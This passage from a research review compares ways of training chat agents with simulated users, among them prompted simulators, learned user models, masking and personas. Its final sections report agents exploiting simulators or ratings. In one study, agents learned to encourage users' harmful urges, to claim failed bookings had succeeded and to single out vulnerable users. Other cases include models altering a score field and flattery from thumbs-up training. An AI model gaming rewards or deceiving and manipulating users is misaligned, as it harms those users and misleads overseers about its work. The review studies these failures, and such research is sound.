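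The user model's advantage over the basic prompted simulator depended heavily on the task. The agent trained with the user model satisfied 12.9 percentage points more checklist items in creative writing, 11.8 more in role-playing and 10.2 more in editing. In mathematics and coding, the two agents did not differ significantly, and training had not made the agent better at calculation or writing correct code. The human test used only writing tasks, so the user model was probably close to its best there.

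Suh and colleagues repeated the main comparison with a starting agent of 1.5 billion parameters. The four simulators ranked in the same order, and the agents trained with them had win rates of 54.9%, 57.9%, 60.2% and 67.0% against the untrained agent. This makes it less likely that the result came from one lucky training run. But both starting agents are very small by 2026 standards. A stronger one might gain less from this training because it already writes well, or gain more because it can use what the user tells it.

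The human test also left out the agent with single-turn training, which did about as well on WildBench as the agent trained with the 14B user model. People preferred the agent trained with the user model to the untrained one, but they might have liked the single-turn agent just as much. Comparing the two trained agents would have been most useful to a developer deciding whether to build a simulator.

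### Agents with unfamiliar simulators

Suh and colleagues also tested every agent with every simulator, including a second user model that no agent had met in training. They trained this one on later WildChat conversations, mostly with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini. The scores are out of 100 and come from the same judge models as in training. Each column is an agent, labelled by its training simulator:

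| Simulator in the test | Untrained | Prompted | Real openings | Personalities | User model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Personalities | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| User model | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second user model | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The agent trained with the basic prompted simulator scored 88.5 with that simulator and 72.9 with the user model. Part of that drop occurs because the user model is harder to satisfy, which lowers every agent's score. It is fairer to compare agents within each row, where they face the same simulated user. With the basic prompted simulator, this agent scored 88.5 and the agent trained with the user model scored 88.7, but with the user model this agent was 9.6 points behind. A developer who tested both agents only with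 the prompted simulator would have seen no reason to prefer either.

The agent trained with the user model had the highest score in every row, including the three with prompted simulators it hadn't trained with, and beat the single-turn agent by 0.9 to 2.2 points. Personalities helped more here than on WildBench, adding about 2 points with each of the user models. An agent trained with impatient or careless users may well handle awkward replies better, which a test of one final reply can't measure.

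When the user model played the user, scores fell as conversations got longer. They fell faster for the agent trained with a prompted simulator and real openings than for the one trained with the user model, so the difference between the two widened. When the prompted simulator played the user, scores stayed roughly flat.

The table is a less reliable predictor of how much people will notice. The agent trained with the basic prompted simulator scored 12 points higher than the untrained agent with either user model, yet people had no preference between the two agents. The tasks were different, which may partly explain this. Another likely reason is that the agent learned to produce what the judge models score highly. Changing the simulated user doesn't correct that if the same judges score the test.

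### Earlier experiments with human partners

Research outside conversation supports training agents with models of real people. According to Suh and colleagues, Micah Carroll and colleagues showed in 2019 that an agent could learn to work with people in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, by practising with a model trained to imitate human players. By contrast, agents that practise with one another can develop conventions that no human partner would guess.

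The reasoning is the same as with the user model, but the partner's behaviour probably matters more in a shared kitchen. An agent that misjudges where its partner is going can block the way and ruin the order, whereas a chat assistant's draft may be useful whatever the user types next.

In *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues (2018) compared a simulator learned from recorded conversations with the older agenda-based kind. They used each simulator to train a policy for recommending restaurants, then tested each policy with the other simulator and with real users. The policy trained with the learned simulator did better in both tests.

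Kreyssig and colleagues' simulator was a small neural network that wrote the user's sentences word by word. In the recordings it learned from, people sometimes changed their minds. Someone might ask for Eritrean food in the south of the city, learn that there was none, and switch to Spanish. The labels for each turn listed only the requirements the person had stated so far, so a requirement new to the labels showed what the person was about to say. A simulator trained on these labels would depend on hints it would not have when training an agent. The researchers therefore copied later requirements back to earlier turns, except where the person had changed them. In training, the simulated user changed its goal only when the agent reported that it could not find a match.

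However, the two simulators differed in their output as well as in how they chose the user's behaviour. The learned simulator produced natural language, while the agenda-based one produced labels such as "food=Spanish". A policy trained on varied sentences may be better prepared for people even if the learned simulator's decisions are no more realistic than the agenda-based one's.

Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, separated the choice of what the user does next from how the user words it. They used 1,310 recorded dialogues to build six simulators for finding and booking restaurants. Some followed rules to choose the user's next action, and others learned to choose it from the recordings. The wording came from templates, retrieved human messages or a neural network. They also planned to evaluate the trained agents by hiring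 crowd workers to talk to them, because they suspected that an agent with a low score on a demanding simulator might still serve people better.

People also rated the simulated dialogues directly, and learning from data did not guarantee a good rating. The simulator that learned both its decisions and its wording in a single network had the lowest overall rating, 2.64, mostly because it was incoherent and strayed from its goal. The simulator that learned its decisions but worded them with templates had the highest, 4.74. Raters found the template simulators much less varied than those that reused human messages, but preferred them overall. Shi and colleagues had much smaller models than simulator builders have today, and their main difficulty was coherence, which large language models have mostly solved.

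### Prompted simulators that did well with people

CollabLLM is the main evidence that a prompted simulator can be good enough for training. Wu and colleagues recruited 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to write the same three kinds of document that Suh and colleagues later used. Each participant worked for at least eight turns with one anonymous agent, which was either the untrained model, the same model prompted to ask more questions, or the trained agent.

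Participants scored the finished document and the conversation from 1 to 10. With the trained agent, 56.9% gave the document a 9 or 10, compared with 39.3% for the untrained model. Of the trained agent's users, 63.8% found it highly engaging, compared with 42.6% for the untrained model. People using the trained agent also finished 10.4% sooner than with the untrained model, and 15.6% sooner than with the model that was only prompted to ask questions.

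The time saved is particularly good evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the writing. It also suggests that the agent had learned to ask more useful questions, since conversations were slower when the model was simply told to ask questions. One participant complained that the prompted model "asked me the same questions over and over". One user of the trained agent also had to repeat information.

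The groups were small, with about 67 users per agent if the 201 participants were divided evenly. With groups that size, the 17.6-point difference in top document ratings has a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 34 points, so its direction is probably right, but its magnitude is very uncertain.

The instructions also suited an agent that asks questions. Participants had to write notes in advance but not paste them all in at once, and were asked to answer the assistant's questions and provide useful information. A simulated user behaves much the same way when prompted to begin vaguely and give details when asked. Someone writing a personal statement the night before a deadline might instead paste in everything and expect a draft.

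Qian and colleagues' result was even more favourable, because their UserRL agents did better with people than with a simulator. The agents played two guessing games, working out what the user was thinking of in one and the hidden twist in a mystery story in the other. The simulator was GPT-4o, and the people were five computer science PhD students.

In the first game, the 4-billion-parameter agent found the answer in 61% of 41 tasks with GPT-4o and 78% with people. The 8-billion-parameter agent found it in 56% with GPT-4o and 78% with people. In the mystery game, the smaller agent scored 0.18 out of 1 with GPT-4o and 0.30 with people.

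The students' hints explain these gains. GPT-4o mostly answered "Yes", "No" or "Maybe", while the students treated the game as something to win together. One told the agent that the event "kind of happens in the past, but not that far". The students were supposed to judge the agent's guesses without revealing the answer, but a hint like this still makes the game easier.

The test is encouraging because it shows that the agents could use a kind of help that was rare in training. It doesn't show that training with a simulator made them better with people, because no untrained agent played with the students, and an untrained agent would have benefited from the hints too. The five volunteers were also unusually helpful users because they knew how language models work. Qian and colleagues call the test preliminary and acknowledge that other participants might behave differently.

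### Why the results differ

UserRL compares two kinds of user rather than two ways of training, so its result doesn't contradict Suh and colleagues'. CollabLLM's result does, because training with Suh and colleagues' prompted simulator produced no measurable benefit for people, while training with CollabLLM's prompted simulator seems to have produced a substantial one.

The prompt is an unlikely cause, because Suh and colleagues adapted it from CollabLLM. But the simulators had different information. For writing tasks, CollabLLM's simulated user had a complete article representing the target document, so it could give a specific answer to almost any question about length, structure or style. Suh and colleagues' simulated user had only a short summary of its goal. If the agent asked about the tone or the ending, the simulator had to make up an answer, which may not have helped the agent earn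 a better score.

The simulators also used different models, GPT-4o-mini in one case and Qwen2.5-14B in the other. This difference probably matters less, because Suh and colleagues gained little from newer and larger prompted simulators.

The difference in rewards is a more promising explanation. CollabLLM rewarded interactivity as well as the result, and its judge gave the highest interactivity score to an assistant that asked all the relevant questions. Suh and colleagues rewarded only helpfulness. Their scoring rubric came from CollabLLM, where Wu and colleagues had used it to judge immediate helpfulness, one of the weaker alternatives to their own reward. That judge had scored the wrong code above a question. Suh and colleagues applied the rubric to whole conversations, which should make it account better for the effects of a response on later turns, but it still did not directly reward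 involving the user.

CollabLLM's reward therefore strongly encouraged its agent to become more engaging, even if the simulated user was unrealistic. In simulated document writing, the agent's interactivity score rose from 46 to as much as 92 out of 100. People also noticed the change. The reward can explain why a prompted simulator was enough for CollabLLM, but it can't explain why the user model helped in Suh and colleagues' experiment, because both agents there had the same reward.

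CollabLLM's training also included document writing, the task its participants were given. Suh and colleagues trained on the whole range of WildChat requests but tested only writing. CollabLLM's participants judged complete conversations with one agent, so they could give credit for a question that led to a better draft ten minutes later. That is difficult when participants have to choose between a question and a finished draft shown side by side.

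The two results are compatible if a prompted simulator can teach useful habits when the agent is rewarded for them directly, and a user model adds a further benefit when the reward is general. An experiment could test this by training agents with each simulator under each reward, giving both simulators the same information about their goals, and having each participant write a whole document with one agent. Including an agent with single-turn training would also show whether simulated conversations benefit people in ways that recorded real ones could not.

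## Training experiments tested on other simulators

Most researchers test a trained agent with simulated users that were not used in training, rather than with people. This cross-simulator test is much older than chat assistants. In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues (2005) observed that researchers rarely tried learned strategies on real users and didn't know how the choice of user model affected those strategies. They therefore tested strategies on user models other than the one used in training.

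If an agent does badly with an unfamiliar simulator, it has probably learned habits that only suit the simulator it trained with. A good result is weaker evidence that its habits suit other users, because the two simulators may share a fault. In the earlier editing example, a second simulator that accepts 80% of wrong edits would also wrongly score the agent that edits at once above the one that asks first, by 0.875 to 0.82. Simulators are likely to share such faults because most are assistant models or are built from one.

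### Calibration with a larger model's conversations

Wang and colleagues, who proved the error bounds for simulated training, also ran an experiment on two tasks modelled on CollabLLM's. In one, the agent helps a user revise a document and is scored by BLEU, which measures how closely the wording of the result matches a target text. In the other, the agent works through a mathematics problem with a simulated student. The researchers trained three versions of the agent, all based on Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The first trained on recorded histories, the second with a prompted 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the user, and the third with the same Qwen model after fine-tuning, which they call calibration.

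| Training | Editing score | Text generated in editing (thousands of tokens) | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 ± 1.5 | 2.47 | 82.3 ± 0.6% |
| Recorded histories | 33.8 ± 1.8 | 3.09 | 85.0 ± 0.0% |
| Uncalibrated simulator | 26.1 ± 1.2 | 4.00 | 89.3 ± 3.4% |
| Calibrated simulator | 34.6 ± 1.0 | 2.27 | 91.5 ± 1.3% |

The ranges are standard deviations over three runs. In mathematics, both simulators helped, and the 2.2 points that calibration added are within the variation between runs. In editing, training with the uncalibrated simulator made the agent clearly worse. Calibration prevented this, but the resulting agent scored only 0.8 points higher than the one trained on recorded histories, a difference that is also within the variation between runs.

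The damage is surprising because the reward was the editing score itself, so the agent gained nothing directly from the simulated user's approval. The prompted simulator may have given away the answer. Wang and colleagues observed that such simulators tend to reveal the correct solution too early. An agent could then score well in training by copying what the user revealed, and do badly with a user who revealed less.

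Wang and colleagues describe calibration as matching human behaviour, but they calibrated on 17,888 conversations in which a much larger language model, Qwen3-235B, played the user. The experiment shows that a small simulator can become better for training agents by imitating a large one. The large model may just have been better at following its instructions, for instance by not revealing the target text. The main text doesn't name the simulator that played the user in the tests. If it resembled Qwen3-235B, the calibrated agent had the advantage of being tested on a simulator similar to the one it trained with.

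### Agents trained with MIMESIS

*MIMESIS* gives a better test of a simulator that learned from people. It trained two 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 agents with GRPO for 100 steps in five of UserRL's eight environments, one with GPT-5.5 as the user and the other with the 9-billion-parameter MIMESIS simulator. The paper then tested both agents in all eight environments with nine simulators not used in training. Five were assistant models prompted to act as users, such as Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and four were purpose-built user simulators.

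The agent trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.54, compared with 26.10 for the one trained with GPT-5.5 and about 18.5 for the untrained model. It beat the GPT-5.5-trained agent with all nine simulators, by 1.46 to 4.55 points. The gap was 4.25 points with GPT-5.6, even though that simulator is GPT-5.5's successor and should have suited the other agent. In Suh and colleagues' cross-simulator table, the agent trained with a learned user model also led in every row.

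As in UserRL, these averages depend heavily on travel planning. The table shows where the improvement came from by averaging the published scores for each environment over the nine simulators. The last column adds scores for a coaching method, and asterisks mark environments that the agents did not train in.

| Environment | Tasks | Trained with GPT-5.5 | Trained with MIMESIS | MIMESIS with coaching |
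|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 471 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 17.4 |
| Customer service | 165 | 14.1 | 15.6 | 14.3 |
| Answering questions by search* | 125 | 46.2 | 49.4 | 51.5 |
| Hidden number rule | 78 | 6.3 | 20.5 | 17.0 |
| Hidden twist in a story | 48 | 26.8 | 26.8 | 31.3 |
| Persuasion | 42 | 34.6 | 43.7 | 45.0 |
| Guessing what the user is thinking of* | 41 | 56.9 | 57.5 | 61.8 |
| Finding the user's real intention* | 40 | 164.9 | 192.9 | 185.0 |

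Scores for finding the user's intention can exceed 100 because they add up rewards from several turns. The persuasion scores leave out Claude Opus 5, which refused to play the user, so every agent scored zero with it.

About two-thirds of the gain from changing the simulator comes from the hidden number rule and finding the user's intention, which together have only 118 tasks. Travel planning, with nearly half the tasks, improved by only half a point. The agents had not trained on finding the user's intention, but practising with users who leave things unsaid should make them better at it. The gain on the number rule is harder to explain. The agent asks for the rule's output for numbers it chooses, so the user's manner should hardly matter.

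The researchers also trained an agent with the MIMESIS simulator and the InfoPO algorithm, which gives a turn more credit if the user's answer changes what the agent does next. This agent averaged about 26.7, barely above the GRPO agent trained with GPT-5.5. A more realistic simulator therefore doesn't guarantee a better agent, and the choice of algorithm mattered almost as much as the choice of simulator.

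The published scores don't include a measure of variation between training runs. Testing the same two agents with nine simulators makes it unlikely that one odd simulator produced the result, but it can't rule out a lucky training run. One of the nine, Osim-8B, also isn't fully independent of MIMESIS, because the two share training data and tasks. It is unclear which part of MIMESIS helped. Practising the 13 difficult behaviours raised MIMESIS's own realism score on τ-bench from 73.9 to 80.2, but the researchers didn't train an agent with a version of MIMESIS that lacked this practice.

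### Coaching from the simulator's private thoughts

After the conversation, the coaching method uses the simulator's private thoughts to identify which of the agent's words were worth repeating. Suppose the agent answers a request for a train to London by listing all 30 departures. The simulated traveller thinks, "I only need to be there by noon", and writes, "Which one should I take?" A third model, the coach, reads the conversation, the agent's reply, the thought and the next message, then writes a short note advising the agent to ask about the arrival time first.

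The program then calculates how probable each word of the agent's original reply was, with and without the note in the context. If $p$ is the probability without the note and $q$ is the probability with it, the word's weight is

$$g = \sigma\left(\beta \ln\frac{q}{p}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is 5. If the note raises a word's probability from 0.2 to 0.3, its weight is about 0.88. If the note lowers it to 0.1, the weight is about 0.03, and if the note makes no difference, the weight is 0.5. Training makes words more probable in proportion to their weights. The complete loss is

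$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} - 0.01\, \mathbb{E}\left[g \ln p\right]$$

The weights stay fixed during the update, and the agent never writes a replacement reply. Words that the note discourages receive almost no reinforcement, but the coaching term doesn't penalise them directly. The coaching term can provide a signal even when every rollout in a GRPO group has the same reward. After training, the agent works without notes or access to anyone's thoughts.

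Coaching raised the average score from 29.54 to 31.09 and helped with all nine simulators, though by only 0.21 points with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Travel planning accounts for roughly the whole net gain, because improvements and losses on the other tasks roughly cancelled out. Scores fell in customer service, the number puzzle and finding the user's intention. Coaching plausibly helps with travel planning because the user has many preferences and their thoughts may reveal which ones the agent overlooked.

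*MIMESIS* includes a proof that weights like these point towards a better policy if, in each situation, words with higher weights also tend to lead to higher rewards. The proof assumes a fixed simulator, so it doesn't guarantee a better policy for real people. If the simulated traveller's thoughts are unlike a real traveller's, the coach turns that error into detailed advice.

### Users who are only partly heard

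Making simulated users more difficult is another way to prepare an agent for real ones. *Not Every User Says It All* tests this with the "weak users" described earlier. The program leaves their opening message intact but replaces each sentence of their replies, with a probability of 0.2 or 0.4, with an "inaudible" marker. The simulator still receives its own complete messages, so the simulated user behaves as if the agent had received every sentence. The task and the user's goals stay the same, so this is a cleaner test than prompting the simulator to be vague.

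The researchers trained Qwen3.5 agents with 2 and 4 billion parameters on ToolWOZ and on the shop tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the user. They trained each agent with GRPO at one level of masking and tested it at all three. The figures are percentages of tasks completed:

| Agent and training | τ²-bench, none hidden | 20% hidden | 40% hidden | ToolWOZ, none hidden | 20% hidden | 40% hidden |
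|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | 46.7 | 40.5 | 32.0 | 77.3 | 72.6 | 69.0 |
| 4B, none hidden | 53.9 | 51.0 | 41.2 | 85.5 | 80.5 | 74.6 |
| 4B, 20% hidden | 45.1 | 39.2 | 40.2 | 84.0 | 82.4 | 77.1 |
| 4B, 40% hidden | 47.1 | 42.2 | 39.2 | 85.9 | 80.5 | 74.8 |
| 2B, untrained | 41.2 | 33.0 | 30.7 | 49.0 | 42.6 | 40.7 |
| 2B, none hidden | 40.2 | 36.6 | 33.3 | 74.9 | 69.2 | 63.7 |
| 2B, 20% hidden | 34.3 | 29.4 | 26.5 | 76.1 | 74.8 | 66.8 |
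| 2B, 40% hidden | 44.4 | 40.5 | 38.9 | 71.2 | 67.7 | 62.1 |

Masking lowered every agent's score, and training with it didn't reliably reduce the harm. With 40% of sentences hidden, the 4B agent trained on complete messages scored 41.2% on τ²-bench, compared with 39.2% for the agent trained with the same masking. On ToolWOZ, they scored 74.6% and 74.8%. Mixing levels of masking or increasing it gradually didn't clearly help either. Training on complete messages did improve performance with masked ones, raising the 4B agent's score on the most heavily masked ToolWOZ tasks by 5.6 points.

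Masked training scored higher in a few of the table's comparisons, but three training runs with identical settings differed by as much as 6.1 points. The tests are also noisy. The 2B agent trained with complete messages scored 46.1% on τ²-bench in one evaluation and 37.3% in each of two more.

The 2B results on ToolWOZ are the least certain because training became unstable, so the finding is better supported for the 4B agents. Another 2B agent, also trained with 40% of sentences hidden, scored 72.0% when tested at that level, compared with 62.1% for the one in the table. The researchers chose the higher-scoring agent's checkpoint because it did best on validation tasks, while the agents in the table come from the end of training.

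The researchers also told the agent that replies might be incomplete and that it should ask the customer to repeat them. The agent then asked five times as often after a masked turn, but success rose by only 1.9 points for the untrained model and fell by 1.2 for the one trained with complete messages. To find out why, the researchers went back to 150 points in ToolWOZ conversations where masking seemed to have removed something important, and continued from each one in different ways. Restoring the lost reply raised the reward by 11.0 points. Asking once for the reply to be repeated recovered 41% of that gain (25% after the researchers corrected mistakes in how they had chosen the cases), while asking after every masked turn recovered only 12%.

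These small agents struggle partly because they can't tell what information they are missing. When the researchers asked which booking details the customer had yet to provide, the 4B agents listed 62–65% of the missing details, but also 53–58% of those they had already received. gpt-oss-120b listed 75% and 2%, respectively, so a larger agent might benefit more from masked practice.

### Difficulty and realism

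Masking makes the simulated user harder to serve, but not necessarily more like a person. It removes sentences regardless of what they contain or how the agent has behaved, whereas a real customer is more likely to leave out an order number they don't have to hand, or to stop answering after being asked the same question twice. The agent can also see from the marker exactly where something is missing, but it gets no such sign when a person forgets to mention a deadline.

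Lack of realism can't explain why masked training failed, though, because the tests used the same masking. The agents evidently didn't learn even the skill that masking was meant to teach. One reason may be that GRPO gives every turn the same credit, but masked training helped only a little with the researchers' own method, STAGPO. With 40% of sentences hidden, STAGPO agents trained under that masking beat those trained with complete messages by 3.9 points at 2 billion parameters and 0.7 points at 4 billion.

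Masking did change the agents' behaviour. On τ²-bench, the simulated user wrote 28.7 sentences per conversation with the 4B agent trained under 40% masking and 19.1 with the one trained on complete messages, in about the same number of turns. Getting users to say more is a reasonable defence against lost sentences, but it would probably annoy users whose messages arrive complete.

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (Chopra, Ghate and colleagues, 2026) bases the difficulty of its simulated users on evidence about people. Its method, Persona Policies, adds personas to the simulator's prompt, which are instructions that change how the user communicates but not the task. A language model repeatedly edits a program that writes ten personas for each task. Each version gets a score for how human its conversations look to a classifier and how well its personas cover the range of real users. Both parts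 of the score use 19 measurements of the user's messages, such as their length and how often the user pushes back. The resulting instructions are practical, such as giving only one requested detail at a time.

In a blind test, people judged 80.4% of the persona conversations to be human, compared with 80.0% of the real ones and 46.5% of those from the ordinary simulator. However, a simulator can score well for human-likeness without behaving like people. On tasks from WildChat, the personas scored 0.990 on the classifier, the same as real users to two decimal places, but their clarification behaviour was slightly less like people's than the unmodified simulator's.

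The researchers then fine-tuned Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, to imitate successful τ²-bench conversations, without reinforcement learning. One version learned only from conversations with the ordinary simulator, and the other from an equal amount of data that also included personas. With four unfamiliar simulators that played sceptical, incoherent, impatient or confused users, the second version did 17% better than the first in relative terms on shop tasks and 8% better on shop and airline tasks combined.

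Chopra and colleagues also tested both agents in 239 conversations with 36 people. The agent trained with personas completed 36.4% of tasks and the other completed 29.5%. If the conversations were divided about evenly, the 95% interval for this 6.9-point difference is roughly −5 to +19 points, so chance could explain it. The drop in unwanted actions, from 18.6% to 10.2%, is more encouraging. The test also favoured the persona-trained agent somewhat, because the website revealed the customer's details to participants gradually and a language model suggested directions and behaviour for them to adopt. People behaving naturally might have pasted in everything at once.

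These results seem to conflict with the masking experiment, but several differences between the studies could explain why. Persona Policies trained its agent only on successful conversations, including some ordinary ones, so the agent always had a good example of how to handle a difficult user. An agent learning by GRPO has to discover how to do this itself. The Gemma model was also about eight times larger than the larger agent in the masking experiment. And a user who gives one detail at a time responds to well-chosen questions, so the agent benefits from learning to ask them. Training the same agent on masked users and on personas, with both methods, could separate these explanations.

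### Stronger and weaker models as the user

Developers also have to choose how capable the simulator should be. Qian and colleagues compared agents trained with GPT-4o and with the cheaper Qwen3-32B as the user. Training with GPT-4o generally gave higher scores, but GPT-4o also played the user in the tests, and they suggest this match probably explains the improvement. They also conclude that training with the weaker simulator transfers well to a stronger one. When GPT-4o played the user in testing, the best 8-billion-parameter agent trained with Qwen3-32B scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which averaged 47.0. However, all their agents had learned from GPT-4o's conversations before reinforcement learning, so it was not really an unfamiliar user.

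In an exploratory study, *Not Every User Says It All* trained one 4B agent with gpt-oss-20b as the simulated user and another with gpt-oss-120b, then tested each agent with both simulators. After four passes through the training tasks, each agent did better than the other with the simulator it was trained with, by 3.9 points with the smaller simulator and 8.8 with the larger. After eight passes, the agent trained with the larger simulator was 3 points ahead with the smaller one, and the two agents tied at 44.1% with the larger. These differences are within the noise, but a developer who stopped after four passes and tested with only one simulator could have concluded that either agent was better, depending on the simulator.

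These results don't suggest that a more capable assistant is reliably better at simulating users for training. Suh and colleagues gained little from larger prompted simulators, and training with the 9-billion-parameter MIMESIS simulator produced a better agent than training with GPT-5.5. The main exception is the calibration experiment, where a small simulator improved by copying a much larger model's examples of how to play the user. That is different from replacing the simulator with a stronger assistant.

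In all the experiments that compared the two, agents trained with a learned or calibrated user did better than agents trained with a prompted one, though the size of the gain and the tasks on which it appeared varied. These scores are hard to translate into a benefit for people, because one of Suh and colleagues' agents improved a good deal with unfamiliar simulators but not with people. The 3.4-point advantage from training with MIMESIS could therefore mean a substantial benefit for real users or none, and no one has yet tested those agents with people.

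## Cases in which an agent learned to exploit its simulated user

An agent exploits its simulated user when it raises its training score through a fault in the simulator or the judge, without doing anything useful for a real user. The exploit stops working as soon as somebody fixes the fault. Poor generalisation is different because the agent has learned a real skill, but one that works in too few situations. For example, an agent that has practised only with tidy messages may do badly with untidy ones.

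An agent that exploits a fault in its simulator can get the same results as one that learns habits suited only to polite, well-organised users. One of Suh and colleagues' agents gained 20 points with its prompted simulator and nothing measurable with people, which could have happened for either reason. To show exploitation, researchers have to identify both the behaviour and the fault that rewards it. Cases with simulated users are rarely as clear as the one in IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, which involved no simulated user. Models that had to submit code in a structured file altered the score field instead of solving the task.

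### Manipulating users for a better rating

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the best demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They studied what would happen if companies trained chatbots on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Their agent, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, almost always behaved acceptably before training. They placed it in four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 different openings written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

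| Situation | What the simulated user rewarded | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|
| A therapy-style chat about an urge such as gambling, theft or violence | Support for the urge | To encourage it |
| A booking, using a tool that always fails | Good news, since the user can't see the tool | To claim success, ignore the failure or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on trying something harmful, such as smoking | The agent's replies after a good experience with it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
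| A political question | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Another copy of the Llama model rated the replies from the user's point of view, except in the advice conversations, where GPT-4o-mini did so. The program read off the probability $P(k)$ that the simulated user gave to each rating from 1 to 10 and used the average:

$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{10} k\,P(k)$$

A user with a 75% chance of giving an 8 and a 25% chance of giving a 4 therefore produced a reward of 7.

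The researchers trained the agent with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples rather than pairs of replies. In each round, they used the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad examples, updated the agent, and collected new conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. One simulated user was a pharmacist with a gambling problem who was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell. The trained agent called the plan clever and suggested how to keep anyone from noticing.

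Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar behaviour, so the result doesn't depend on one small model. When the researchers asked the agent to write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's good. That reasoning may not reflect how the model chose its reply.

### When only a few users are vulnerable

Most people with a gambling problem would presumably not reward a therapist for encouraging it, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into "gameable" users, who rated encouragement highly, and users who preferred honest advice. The agent received a short description of each user, which portrayed the gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the agent learned to encourage their harmful urges while advising everyone else properly.

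A made-up example shows why a small share can be enough. Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 4, while other users rate them 3 and 8. If a fraction $p$ of users is gameable, the average ratings are

$$\text{encourage everyone: } 3 + 6p, \qquad \text{advise everyone: } 8 - 4p, \qquad \text{target: } 8 + p$$

An agent that can't tell users apart does better by encouraging them all only if more than half are gameable, but an agent that can tell them apart gains from encouraging only the gameable ones, whatever their share $p$. When $p$ is 2%, this targeting raises the average from 7.92 to 8.02, which a developer watching the average would hardly notice. Selecting extreme conversations probably helps the agent find this small gain, because a conversation that delights a gameable user is likely to rank in the top sixteenth.

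The agent could learn which users were gameable even when their descriptions didn't mention gullibility. In one version, half the users were gameable and the only clue was a favourite colour. The agent learned that the gameable users were the ones who liked red rather than blue. It learned this faster than it had learned from descriptions of gullibility, perhaps because a model with safety training is more careful with someone it has been told is gullible. In another version, both groups began with identical messages, and the agent had to use their answers to tell them apart. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

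### The attempted fixes

The first fix was to mix standard safety examples into every round. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, harmful behaviour fell only slightly. The agent's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity did improve, so they overstated how much safer it had become. These tests were also poor at detecting the harmful behaviour. Agents trained with gameable users often scored about the same as the original model, and when only 2% of users were gameable, the scores did not differ.

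The second fix used GPT-4o-mini as a separate judge to remove harmful conversations before training. Williams and colleagues tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that used the rejected conversations as thumbs-down examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking task, filtering stopped the agent from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the agent learned to discourage users from booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. The judge missed much of this even though it could see the failed tool calls and had been told that hiding an error was deceptive.

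The researchers observed these exploits directly, since they could read the harmful replies and knew which feedback rewarded them. They also designed the faults, some of which are unrealistic, such as a tool that always fails or a harmful action that reliably leads to better ratings. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. In exploratory runs of up to ten exchanges, training was too unstable to increase the harm further. The experiment therefore shows that this behaviour can develop, but not how often it would with real users.

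The problem comes from treating a user's rating as a measure of what is good for that user, so a more realistic simulator wouldn't solve it. Some real people want a chatbot to approve of a bad idea, and a simulator that reproduced them perfectly would still reward the agent for approving.

### Evidence from real ratings

Williams and colleagues used no human participants, partly because exposing people to such an agent would have been unethical. They point to a study from the same year by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, who found in a less dangerous setting that training on human feedback can teach a model to convince people that wrong answers are right.

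In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model was too flattering. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, an opinion piece, attributes this to training on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in OpenAI's product. If so, this is the closest thing to a replication with real users, though it doesn't show that GPT-4o singled out vulnerable people, only that it flattered users in general. The same mechanism occurs in other training methods. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, explains that a reward model learns from human preferences to score agreement highly, and the agent then learns to agree even more.

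### Accepting wrong answers and revealing right ones

Wang and colleagues describe two faults in prompted simulators that should be easy to exploit. The simulated user may accept a wrong answer, or it may reveal the correct one, which is in its instructions. They conclude that their uncalibrated simulator had these faults and that the agent learned to exploit them.

Their evidence for this is indirect. The simulated user's approval didn't count towards the reward, so the agent is more likely to have exploited leaks than to have sought approval. Exploiting leaks would explain the agent's lower editing score, but so would other unhelpful habits, and it is hard to reconcile with the agent's improvement in mathematics.

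The paper's case studies don't show whether an agent exploited the uncalibrated simulator, because they compare the untrained agent with the one trained on the calibrated simulator. In one, the untrained agent misreads a function with nested square roots, and the simulated student repeatedly corrects it over 14 turns rather than accepting the mistake. No transcript shows the uncalibrated simulator giving away an answer or the agent copying it, so exploitation here is an inference from the scores.

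According to an appendix, Qwen3-235B, the model used for the calibration conversations, also played the user in the tests, so the other agent may have done worse partly because the user was unfamiliar to it.

One of the case studies does reveal a weakness in the reward, though the paper presents it as a success. The task is to pick two numbers from 1 to 5 and find the chance that their sum is greater than their product. The correct way to rearrange the condition is

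$$x + y > xy \iff (1-x)(1-y) < 1$$

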